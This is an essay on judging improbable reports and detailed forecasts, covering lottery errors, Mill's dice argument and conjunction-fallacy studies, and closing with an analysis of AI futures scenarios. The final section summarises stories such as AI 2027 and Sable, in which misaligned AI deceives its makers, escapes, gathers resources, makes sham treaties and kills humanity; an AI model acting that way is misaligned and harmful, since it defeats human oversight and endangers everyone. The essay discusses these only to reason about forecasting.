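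Lotteri- og stiftelsestilsynet's *Vedtak om ilegging av overtredelsesgebyr* (2025), the decision in which Norway's gambling regulator fined Norsk Tipping 10 million kroner, explains the mistake. The prizes arrived in eurocents, and the software should have divided them by 100 to get euros. After a programmer tidied up the code, the software multiplied them by 100 instead. The company took the false amounts down after 35 minutes. According to Norsk Tipping's *Vi er lei oss over å ha skuffet så mange* (2025), it paid out no wrong prizes, but some customers had already started planning holidays, renovations or flat purchases.

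Suppose a normal drawing gives five Norwegians more than a million kroner each, and an error like this affects one drawing in a thousand. Over a thousand drawings, about 5,000 people would get a correct message saying they had won more than a million, and 47,000 would get a false one. A player who gets such a message should therefore assume it is probably wrong. But if the same lottery published wrong winning numbers after one drawing in a thousand, a reader could usually be 99.9 percent sure of the numbers.

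A mistake in the winning numbers usually replaces one ordinary line with another, but the faulty code turned every small prize into a large one. Many players could also have checked the amount against their own tickets. Those with the smallest prize had matched two main numbers and one extra number, which does not normally win a million or more.

### Ten double sixes

Some reports make people suspicious because the result looks too neat. The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert thought that regular results were physically less probable than irregular ones, even though mathematicians gave them equal chances. If a pair of dice kept coming up double six, he asked, wouldn't we be certain before the tenth throw that they were rigged?

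Mill replied in *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief* that fair dice produce ten double sixes as often as any other series of ten throws specified in advance. The chance is one in 3,656,158,440,062,976. No player has ever seen that run or any other given series, but nobody would remember not having seen the others. Mill thought that people also compare the ten double sixes with all the irregular series combined, which are much more common.

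He agreed with d'Alembert that we would blame the dice, but for a different reason. Once we have seen the throws, we have to decide what caused them. Suppose that one pair of dice in a million always lands on double six. Each double six is 36 times as probable with the loaded pair as with a fair one, so each multiplies the odds that the dice are loaded by 36. After four double sixes in a row, the dice are more likely to be loaded than fair. After ten, the odds that they are loaded are more than 3 billion to 1. An irregular series does not raise the odds in this way, because hardly anyone makes dice that produce one particular irregular series.

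Mill then changed the example. We have tested the dice ourselves and know they are fair, and someone who threw them while we were away reports ten double sixes in a row. The only question now is whether to believe the report. Mill reasoned that if it is less credible than a report of an irregular series, this must be because people are more likely to make it falsely. He thought they are, since a run of sixes excites wonder and people like to astonish each other.

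Even a weak tendency of this kind makes the report unbelievable. Suppose that the witness gives a false account of ten throws one time in a thousand, and that one false account in a thousand claims ten double sixes. The witness then falsely claims ten double sixes once in a million accounts, while fair dice produce them once in 3.7 quadrillion series of ten throws. The odds against the report are about 3.7 billion to 1. If the same witness reported an irregular series that a liar would have no particular reason to choose, the report would be right 999 times in a thousand.

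The two questions also affect each other. If we had not tested the dice, and one pair in a million were loaded, the witness would have about one chance in a million of throwing ten double sixes. That is about the same as the chance of the false claim, so the report would be about as likely to be true as false. A person who trusts the witness might therefore conclude that the throws happened and that the dice were loaded.

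### Repeats and runs in real lotteries

Bulgaria's national lottery drew 4, 15, 23, 24, 35 and 42 on 6 September 2009 and again on 10 September. Reuters put the chance at less than one in 4 million. The Wall Street Journal's *Odds Are, Stunning Coincidences Can Be Expected* put it at one in 5.2 million, which fits a draw of six numbers from 42.

The report was true. A machine drew both sets of numbers on live television, in a different order each time, and a reprinted result would not explain that. But a reader who saw only the printed numbers should have suspected that the newspaper had reprinted the old result, as the *Fresno Bee* once did.

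Whether the draw was fair was a separate question. The sports minister ordered an investigation, which found no wrongdoing. A record eighteen people had all six numbers the second time because they had bet on the previous result, which anyone could do without inside knowledge. Each won only about $7,700. Someone fixing the draw for money would have done better to choose numbers that nobody else was likely to play and that would not attract an inquiry.

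The statistician David Hand explains such repeats by the number of chances they have to occur. Scientific American's *Statistician David J. Hand Shows How the Seemingly Improbable Becomes a Sure Thing* gives his result that after 43 years, a lottery is more likely than not to have drawn some set of numbers twice. The wait is this short because the number of pairs of drawings grows much faster than the number of drawings. Hand's figure fits a game that draws six numbers out of 49 twice a week. At the odds of one in 5.2 million, about 2,700 drawings, or 26 years, would be enough. Those drawings form about 3.6 million pairs, each with one chance in 5.2 million of matching.

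Two matching drawings in a row are much rarer, since 2,700 drawings contain only 2,699 consecutive pairs. Even with two drawings a week for all of the lottery's 52 years, the chance of a consecutive repeat would have been only about one in a thousand. But the world has many lotteries, so one such repeat somewhere is not very surprising. A year after the Bulgarian case, an Israeli lottery drew the same numbers twice within a month, and listeners called radio stations to complain that someone had fixed it.

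South Africans had a similar argument after the PowerBall draw of 1 December 2020, which produced 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with 10 as the bonus number. Any particular set had about one chance in 42 million. Buchsbaum (2020), in *South African lottery draws consecutive 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10*, reports that 20 winners shared the jackpot, that people on social media called the lottery a scam, and that the regulator promised a review. According to The Citizen's *Odd PowerBall numbers raise questions; no funny business says Commission*, the regulator found nothing improper.

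The number of winners is weak evidence of fraud. Many people play consecutive numbers, so a draw of consecutive numbers will produce many winners whether or not it is fair. A fault in the electronic system that chose the numbers would be a better rival explanation, because a program that counts upwards instead of choosing at random would produce consecutive numbers. But the numbers came out in the order 8, 5, 9, 7, 6, which does not fit a simple counting error.

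That order comes from Szrek2Solutions, which supplied the system and also announced that its audit had confirmed the draw. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, so its assurance deserves less weight than an outside audit would. Its arithmetic is easier to trust because anyone can check it. Of the 42 million possible results, 15 consist of five consecutive numbers with the next number as the bonus. The company calculated a one in 2,264 chance of seeing one of them in six years of South Africa's two PowerBall games. It added that people would have been just as suspicious of other patterns, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, so the chance of some suspicious-looking result was higher.

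### Why some improbable results surprise us

Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, examines the philosopher Paul Horwich's general account of how results like these differ from ordinary ones. Suppose one die gives 1642346124 in ten rolls and another gives 5555555555. If the dice are fair, both series had the same tiny probability. On Horwich's account, an improbable result is surprising only if it makes us much less confident in the assumptions that made it look improbable. This happens when an alternative we had thought unlikely would make the result highly probable. Ten fives cast doubt on the fairness of the die because a die weighted towards five would produce them, whereas the first series suggests no such alternative.

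Critics including George Schlesinger replied that we can still be surprised after ruling out every alternative explanation. Harker objects similarly in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) that ten fives would surprise us even more if we had conclusive evidence that the die was fair. Baras answers that this confuses a feeling with a reason to look for an explanation. Someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery is astonished but has no reason to think anything but luck was involved. Similarly, if we are certain that the die is fair, we should attribute the ten fives to chance, however strange they feel.

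Baras thinks deciding which alternatives to allow is a worse problem for the account. The series 3535353535 also seems to need an explanation, but no ordinary weighting of a die would produce it. We could imagine a magician who controls the die and likes that pattern. But we could equally imagine one who likes 1642346124, or any other series, so every series would be surprising.

One solution is to allow only alternatives that had a reasonable probability beforehand. Baras accepts that this gives the right answers, but objects that Bayes' theorem then gives them without anyone having to call the result striking. In his example, an alternative with a prior probability of 1 percent would make the result 90 percent probable, and the result had an overall probability of 1 percent. The theorem raises the alternative's probability to 90 percent. Another solution is to allow only alternatives that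 stand out, but Baras replies that an absurd alternative, such as a demon who loves one particular series, may stand out too.

This is a serious objection for philosophers who want strikingness to be a separate reason for belief. Bhogal (2024), in *Calling for Explanation*, a review of Baras's later book of that title, notes that reasoning from strikingness plays a central part in arguments about God and about mathematical truth. For judging dice and lotteries, it does not matter if Bayes' theorem accounts for the inference, because we can include the magician in the calculation like any other cause. Suppose that someone secretly arranges one in 10,000 series of ten rolls, and is equally likely to choose any of a thousand tidy patterns. Since there are about 60 million possible series, each tidy pattern comes up by arrangement about six times as often as by chance, while 1642346124 almost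 never comes up by arrangement. The remaining difficulty is practical, because we seldom know how common such people are or which patterns they like.

### Whether a claim is evidence for itself

The striking reports discussed so far have mostly deserved extra doubt, but the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2007 that an extraordinary claim can itself be evidence for what it asserts, since people seldom make such claims without good reason. In the blog discussion *Extraordinary Physics*, he said more carefully that a statement is not its own evidence, but that someone's making it is evidence, though sometimes weak.

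Hanson's argument led to a disagreement with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky over when to demand extraordinary evidence. By Hanson's account in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, he thought we should demand it when people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence justifies, while Yudkowsky thought we should when a claim has a very low prior probability. The lottery supports Hanson, since a winning number has a very low prior, yet an ordinary report is enough for us to believe it. But Yudkowsky had a good reply about claims such as coffee breaking the law of conservation of energy. People hardly ever lie about this, so someone who said it would be giving us unusually strong evidence. We should still not believe them, because the claim's low prior far outweighs that evidence.

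Hanson's model uses disasters, which become rarer as they become more severe. Suppose that disasters ten times as severe are a tenth as common. If false reports of them are also a tenth as common, a report of the larger disaster is as credible as a report of the smaller one. If people like to exaggerate, and false reports of the larger disaster are half as common as those of the smaller one, the odds that a report of the larger disaster is true are a fifth as high.

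Hanson's argument works best for witnesses who know how strange their story sounds. Mill and Venn both said that some people check more carefully before they report something extraordinary. Suppose such a person says a pair of tested dice came up double six three times in a row, which has one chance in 46,656. If she would claim this falsely only once in a million times, the odds are about 21 to 1 that she is right. But even if she would falsely claim ten double sixes in a row only once in a billion times, the odds against that report would be more than 3 million to 1.

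## Why detail counts against a prediction but not against a report

When Laplace's witness reports that number 79 was drawn from the urn, he has a nine in ten chance of being right. Someone who predicts 79 before the draw has a one in a thousand chance, even though the prior probability of 79 is the same in both cases.

In *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief*, Mill takes up Venn's point and contrasts "the improbability of a mere guess being right" with "the improbability of an alleged fact being true". A *report* comes from someone whose statement depends on what happened, and a *guess* from someone without access to the outcome. A person who missed last night's draw and names a number anyway is guessing, although the draw is over. An astronomer who predicts the minute at which next year's eclipse will begin is not guessing, because she works from the motions of the Earth and Moon, which also determine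 when the eclipse begins. If it were due an hour later, her figure would be an hour later too.

This dependence shows up in the likelihood ratio. Laplace's witness says "79" nine times in ten when 79 comes up, and once in 9,990 times when another number does. The ratio is 8,991, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 9 to 1. A guesser who names 79 because it is his house number would name it just as often whether or not it was going to come up, so his ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999.

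If the urn held a million numbers, the witness's report would be just as credible, but the guess would have only one chance in a million of being right. Detail can help someone who had access to the facts, as it helped the seven construction workers who claimed the lottery prize in Ontario. But when a forecaster has no access to the outcome, each added detail gives the prediction another way to be wrong, so the lottery argument for believing reports doesn't apply to predictions.

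### Knowing the score, but not that the ticket lost

*Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (DeRose 1996) discusses a version of a puzzle about knowledge that shows a similar contrast. You hold one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with one winner, and you haven't heard the result. Your ticket has almost certainly lost, but it seems wrong to say you know it has. You also read in the newspaper that the Chicago Bulls beat the New York Knicks 95 to 83, and it seems fine to say you know the Bulls won. Yet the newspaper is more likely to be wrong about the game than you are to have won the lottery, because newspapers sometimes get scores wrong. DeRose's own newspaper had several times given each team the other's score.

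DeRose argues that we tend to deny that people know something if they would have believed it even if it were false. If your ticket had won, you would still think it had lost, because the odds would be the same. If the Bulls had lost, the paper would have reported it and you would have believed the report. This also explains why we say that people know they lost once they have heard the winning numbers on the radio, even though announcers make mistakes too, because a winner who heard the broadcast would no longer think she had lost.

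DeRose uses two invented cases to test many people's first explanation of the difference between lotteries and newspapers, which is that somebody has to win a lottery but no newspaper has to be wrong. In the first case, a billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one of 100 million numbers. There will probably be no winner, but you still don't seem to know that your ticket lost. In the second, a newspaper prints more than a million copies of each edition and adopts a system that makes its scores more reliable overall but reverses every score in one copy. Some reader must have the bad copy, yet most of us would still say we knew that the Bulls had won. We wouldn't claim to know that our own copy was a good one. DeRose's explanation predicts this too, since the reader with the bad copy also thinks it is good.

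Dana Nelkin gives a rival explanation, which covers rational belief as well as knowledge, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven. Nelkin argues that a high statistical probability alone never makes it rational to believe something outright. Someone who reads that the British Parliament has postponed a vote assumes that the postponement helps to explain the news story. If the vote went ahead, the reader has to give up part of that reasoning, such as the assumption that the reporter knew what had happened. But a person who expected to lose the lottery and then wins doesn't have to give up any of their reasoning, because the odds were what they seemed. On this view, it is rational to believe that the ticket very probably lost, but not to believe outright that it lost.

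Turri and Friedman (2013), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, checked whether ordinary people share the philosophers' judgements. They told 143 people about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her ticket has lost. The reason for her conclusion varied:

| Ellen's reason | Participants who said she knew |
|---|---|
| A ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning | 20% |
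| The news gave a different number, and newscasters misreport it one time in ten million | 66% |
| The news gave a different number | 80% |

The chance of error was the same in the top two rows, so the size of the risk can't explain the gap between them. In another of Turri and Friedman's experiments, 91 percent of participants denied that a shopper knew a ticket was a loser, but 80 percent said she was justified in believing it. That is a problem for Nelkin's view as an account of how people ordinarily judge, though people could be wrong about what is rational. Turri and Friedman tested three explanations, but not DeRose's. They suspect that people who deny knowledge in these cases are partly using a stock phrase. Some philosophers also reject the puzzle's starting point. In *DeRose On Lotteries*, Baumann (2020) defends the idea that one can know a ticket has lost.

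A gambler should care about the odds and would be safer betting that a lottery ticket will lose than that a newspaper has printed the right winning number. The puzzle matters for predictions because DeRose and Nelkin both look for a link between a belief and the fact it is about. A newspaper provides that link for a winning number, however improbable the number was. A forecaster's details usually have no such link, so their probability depends on whatever made them likely beforehand.

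### Ten likely steps

Under the *conjunction rule*, the probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either claim. If A and B are both true, A is true, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). The probability of both is P(A) × P(B | A), the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A is true.

Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A reader who checks the steps one by one will find each one likely, and may not notice that the forecast as a whole will probably fail.

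The condition "if all the earlier ones have happened" matters because the events may be connected. If two events each have a probability of one half but always occur together, the probability of both is one half, not one quarter. Multiplying separate probabilities while ignoring such connections can make a sensible forecast look absurd.

The 0.11 is also the probability of the whole sequence, which may differ from the probability of the final event. The final event can't be more probable than 0.11 if the ten steps are the only way to reach it, but it may be quite likely if it can happen in other ways.

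### The forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people who forecast for a living follow the conjunction rule. Their 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983. Everyone answered on a scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

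The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension. (These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) Adding an invasion made the forecast seem more than three times as likely, although any year with both events is also a year with a suspension.

A question about oil gave a similar result. The average estimated probability was 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. They also asked 245 students about a flood that would drown more than a thousand people in North America. The average estimate was 2.2 percent for such a flood from any cause,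 and 3.1 percent for one caused by an earthquake in California.

In each of these questions, the added detail supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. The first estimate is higher, and it raises the second.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of each question, so none of them contradicted himself. We also can't tell from the averages which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who read only about a suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But a forecaster who is reminded of a possible invasion should raise the estimate for a suspension too, so that it stays at least as high as the estimate for both events together.

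Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to be alarmed by the word "and", and suggests from these results that they should have cut the probability by a factor of at least four. Noticing the "and" is good advice, but the right factor varies with the detail, since adding B to A multiplies the probability by P(B | A). Adding "and the ambassadors will go home" to a forecast of suspended diplomatic relations barely lowers its probability, while adding an invasion of a particular country lowers it a great deal, unless almost nothing else could cause a suspension.

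### Did people misunderstand the question?

The best-known criticism of such experiments concerns another problem in the same 1983 article. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that she cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most then rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

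Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people are not making a mistake about probability, because they don't take the word in its mathematical sense. The description of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question. Listeners assume that people tell them things for a reason, so they take the question to be about what is plausible or makes a credible story. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imagined participant who was not a native speaker of German. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Of the 15 students who ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

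The wording of the question affects how often people make the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for men who met both conditions than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 percent made the error. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that a question about numbers of people is harder to misunderstand.

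Kahneman and Hertwig had also disagreed about whether some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone who is either. They later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) found that asking for numbers of people did not by itself remove the conjunction effect, although the effect disappeared for some wordings when they removed filler questions.

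Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated this work with 1,032 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. The average was about 10 for "bank tellers", 19 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 20 for the clearer "bank tellers and are feminists", so confusion over "and" does not seem to explain the effect. The effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. His averages were 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans and artists. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found the Linda effect again in a survey of 2,058 Americans in which separate groups judged the two descriptions.

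People still make some errors when there is no personality to describe. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) discusses a game in which one player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips and eight red ones. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag with eight blue chips and two red ones. The single player's chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.16, but in an earlier study 29 percent of adults chose the team. In the paper's own three studies, adults who made more errors of this sort also tended to make more errors about people's characters. The ambiguity of the word "probability" can hardly explain a wrong answer about who will win a game.

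The criticism seems weaker for the Istanbul forecasts than for the Linda problem. The forecasters were professionals choosing among percentages, and as Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, those who saw only the suspension had no reason to read it as a suspension without an invasion. Some may still have answered according to how convincing the story was. The replications above used Linda and James, so they support the Istanbul result only indirectly. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so we can't infer from their results how often forecasters make this mistake in ordinary work.

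### A thousand paths to each outcome

People who know the conjunction rule can use it to attack almost any detailed prediction. This is a mistake if the alternative would look just as improbable when described in the same detail.

Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging by stories favours the success of a plan, which needs one sequence of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. In the ten-step forecast, the chance that everything works is 0.107. The chance that the first failure comes at step four is 0.102, and it is lower for each later step. Each of these failures is therefore less probable than success, but failure of some sort is more than eight times as probable as success.

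To avoid this problem, we should compare rival claims at *equal grain*, that is, with the same amount of detail. Suppose outcome A has a probability of 0.2, outcome B has a probability of 0.8, and 1,000 equally likely paths lead to each. Each path to A then has a probability of 0.0002, and each path to B has a probability of 0.0008.

Someone who wants to dismiss A can pick any path to it and truthfully say that the odds against that path are 4,999 to 1. But the odds against any one path to B are 1,249 to 1, so the same argument would also rule out B, even though one of the two has to happen. These probabilities are small only because we divided each outcome into a thousand paths. Since we divided both by the same number, a path to B is still four times as probable as a path to A, just as B is four times as probable as A.

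The number of words in a story is only a rough guide to how specific it is. If there were 10,000 equally likely paths to B instead of 1,000, each would have a probability of 0.00008. A path to A would then be 2.5 times as probable as a path to B, although B would still be four times as probable as A.

Forecasts about wars, markets or advanced AI are often stories, some more detailed than others. Suppose each detail in a story has a probability of one half, given the outcome and the details before it. A story with three details is then 1/8 as probable as the outcome alone, and a story with twelve is 1/4,096 as probable.

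| | With 3 details | With 12 details |
|---|---|---|
| Story ending in A | 0.025 | 0.00005 |
| Story ending in B | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

If one person tells the three-detail story of A and another tells the twelve-detail story of B, the story of A is 128 times as probable, even though B is the likelier outcome. This is because the nine extra details divide the probability of B's story by 512. A reader who bet on A because its story was more probable would lose four times out of five. When both stories have three details, or both have twelve, B's story is four times as probable as A's.

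Some readers will make the opposite mistake. If the Istanbul result is typical, many will find the twelve-detail story more convincing than the three-detail one because it explains how everything happens. Here that would lead them to the more likely outcome, but for a bad reason, since a long story about A would have impressed them just as much.

How much the details matter also depends on what the forecaster is claiming. If she predicts all twelve, it is fair to object that she will almost certainly get something wrong. If she only wants to show how an outcome could happen, her story is one example, and the outcome could happen in other ways. In the case with 1,000 paths to each outcome, ruling out one path to A reduces the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.19984. Ruling out a step that many of the paths share can reduce it far more. If every path to A requires the same law to pass, and the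 law fails, A is impossible.

A correct forecast is also more useful when it is detailed. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, "inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent" may be a better forecast than "between 3 and 12 percent", although it is less likely to be true. Being right more often does not by itself make the vaguer forecaster better.

### Forecasters with a record

A forecaster whose detailed predictions keep coming true deserves some of the trust we give a witness. Suppose each week has one of 1,000 equally likely results, and a forecaster has named the right one in 30 of the last 100 weeks. Someone guessing at random would have less than a one in ten chance of being right even once in that time. Her forecasts must depend on whatever produces the results, even if nobody knows how.

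If her wrong forecasts are spread evenly over the possible results, she is about 428 times as likely to name a given result when it is going to happen as when it isn't. When she names one for next week, its probability rises from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. With the same number of possibilities, a report from Laplace's witness raises the probability of the reported result to 90 percent.

A predictor's record has to include her failures. Millican's Psychic Sam could point to a correct lottery prediction only because he advertised so many wrong ones. The earlier predictions also have to be about as detailed as the new one. Someone may be right nine times in ten about yes-or-no questions and then predict a story with twelve details. Even if each detail is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 28 percent chance of being true. The details may also be harder to predict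 than the answers in her record. Someone who predicts every morning that a desert will get no rain will soon have an excellent record, but that record is little evidence that she can predict the date and hour of the next storm.

A record of correct predictions also gives us less secure grounds for trusting someone than knowing how they found out. We can ask a witness where she was standing and whether she could see the ball, but we may have to infer from past results that a forecaster's predictions are connected to the outcomes, and that connection may not last. A racing tipster with a friend at the stables could name winners for years, then go back to guessing when the friend retires, and the people who follow his tips might not know that anything had changed.

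## Detailed stories of AI takeover and of AI going well

Several widely read forecasts about advanced AI are stories with dates, company names and turning points. In some, AI systems take control of the world from people, and in others they cure most diseases and make nearly everyone richer. The writers can't know the outcome, so each detail they add makes the story less likely to come true as written. That is not a reason to dismiss the story's ending.

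### The stories and what their authors claim for them

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is probably the best known of these stories. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, while China steals one of its models and stays close behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. Researchers notice warning signs, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a committee of executives and officials decides to keep going.

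In the "race" ending of AI Futures Project's account, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Officials come to rely on the successor for almost everything. In 2029 it makes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. In mid-2030 the AI created under the deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the system down. They replace it with less capable models that reason in readable English, and by January 2028 they have a model with the goals they wanted.

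*AI 2027* aimed for "predictive accuracy", but its authors also called the story only "one of many possible futures". When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, though their median dates were later. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown ending.

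Another author, Eli Lifland, discussed the details in a podcast episode, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. They chose the answers they thought most likely for the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, but often had to choose something improbable for smaller ones. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", and said that any other specific answer would have been unlikely too.

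Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and secretly gathers money and helpers. It releases a virus that gives people cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour. Eventually Sable becomes far more intelligent and everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares present the events as one illustration among many and predict only the ending. They are very confident in that prediction, writing that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

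The optimistic stories have fewer events. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected that systems that could find novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026 and that robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He thought intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He gave no probability for the whole scenario, which depends on people solving the alignment problem first.

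In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described what powerful AI might do "if everything goes right". He imagined 50 to 100 years of progress in biology happening in 5 to 10, with cures for most cancers and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. He included many details because he thought "a concrete vision does more to advance discussion" than an abstract one, and he hoped to capture the flavour of the future "even if most details end up being wrong". The essay is explicitly about the upside, so it isn't a forecast that everything will go right.

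### From an unlikely story to an unlikely ending

A reader of *AI 2027* might argue that the race ending will almost certainly not happen, because it needs a stolen model, a leaked memo, a reckless committee, a sham treaty and a dozen biological weapons, all roughly on schedule. The reader might then conclude that the danger of an AI takeover is negligible.

A detailed story of AI takeover is unlikely to come true exactly as written, as its authors would agree, but it doesn't follow that a takeover is unlikely. By the conjunction rule, a takeover is at least as probable as any one story of it. The story's probability is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a takeover, and showing that a takeover is unlikely would require an upper bound.

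A takeover can be far more likely than a detailed story of one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the probability of a takeover is 0.3 and, if one happens, the probability that the AI has the goals in the story is 0.15, which is in the middle of Lifland's range. Suppose also that the probability is 0.1 for the sham treaty, 0.2 for the biological weapons and 0.15 for the takeover happening in 2030, each conditional on the details before it. The probability of the whole story is then about 0.000135, or one in 7,400. Someone who put the probability of a takeover at 0.003 and kept the other numbers would get one in 740,000. Both people can truthfully call the story extremely unlikely, even though their probabilities of a takeover differ by a factor of 100.

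A realistic story has to contain some unlikely events. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely event for the next month will leave out every strange event. But over five years, the chance that nothing strange happens is only 0.97⁶⁰, about 16 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, and notes that adding more would have given critics more to object to.

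A detail of the story affects the probability of a takeover if some AIs would fail without it. If biological weapons turned out not to work, an AI that had planned to use them might fail, or it might find another method. In the example, the probability of a takeover would fall from 0.3 to 0.24 if every such AI failed, and would stay at 0.3 if every one found another method. Lifland thinks they would find another method. He says the outcome is "overdetermined" once people defer to misaligned AIs that run everything, and that the team chose the weapons because the story needed some mechanism.

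By contrast, every version of the race ending requires that the AI is misaligned and that people fail to notice or stop it. A good reason to expect developers to find and fix misaligned goals would therefore count against every version. Giving such a reason is harder than objecting to the sham treaty, but it would lower the probability of a takeover by much more.

### The same argument against a good future

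Someone who expects disaster can make the same mistake with the slowdown ending. It requires a 6–4 vote to go the right way, isolated copies of Agent-4 to fail to agree on a story, and a new training method to work within a few months while a rival catches up. Lifland agrees that people in this ending get luckier than they should expect to. But the low probability of this ending doesn't show that avoiding disaster is improbable, because it could happen in other ways. For example, people might start earlier, or the AI might not be misaligned.

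Amodei's essay is even easier to attack this way. Multiplying the chances of curing most cancers, doubling the human lifespan and achieving very fast growth in poor countries, all within a decade or so, would give a small number. But a world where only half of those cancers were cured and the lifespan stayed the same could still be very good.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, is a detailed story of success that follows the group's earlier *AI 2027*. It describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though "plausible enough to aim for". According to Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained*, the group puts the chance that this plan happens at 3 to 15 percent, and the chance that the world races ahead at full speed at 25 to 50 percent.

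The first range is not the chance that AI goes well, which also depends on how other courses would end. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plan has a 10 percent chance of happening and would end well 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that a full-speed race has a 40 percent chance and would end well 20 percent of the time, and that everything else has a 50 percent chance and would end well 30 percent of the time. The total chance of a good outcome is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.15, or 31 percent. The recommended plan is by far the safest course in this example, but about three-quarters of that 31 percent comes from the other courses.

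Optimistic and pessimistic stories are also hard to compare because they seldom give the same amount of detail. A short story can depend on improbable steps that it doesn't spell out, even though its brevity makes it seem more likely. Altman's essay seems more likely than *AI 2027* because it is a few pages long and *AI 2027* is the length of a short book. But the essay treats solving the alignment problem as one step, which the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* breaks into interrogations, two new models and a change of training method. The two endings of *AI 2027* make a fairer comparison, since the same people wrote both from the same starting point.

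Other outcomes are possible besides these two. Alexander expected that even if people aligned AI, power would by default end up with a few dozen executives and officials, in what he called "technofeudalism". So a reader convinced that AI takeover was unlikely would still not know whether to expect the future in Amodei's essay.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who find their story too specific by distinguishing hard calls about the future from easy ones. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. A beginner playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They think the route to human extinction is a hard call and extinction itself is an easy one.

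An ending can certainly be more predictable than any path to it. The probability of a takeover is a weighted average over all the paths that events might follow:

P(takeover) = P(path 1) × P(takeover | path 1) + P(path 2) × P(takeover | path 2) + ...

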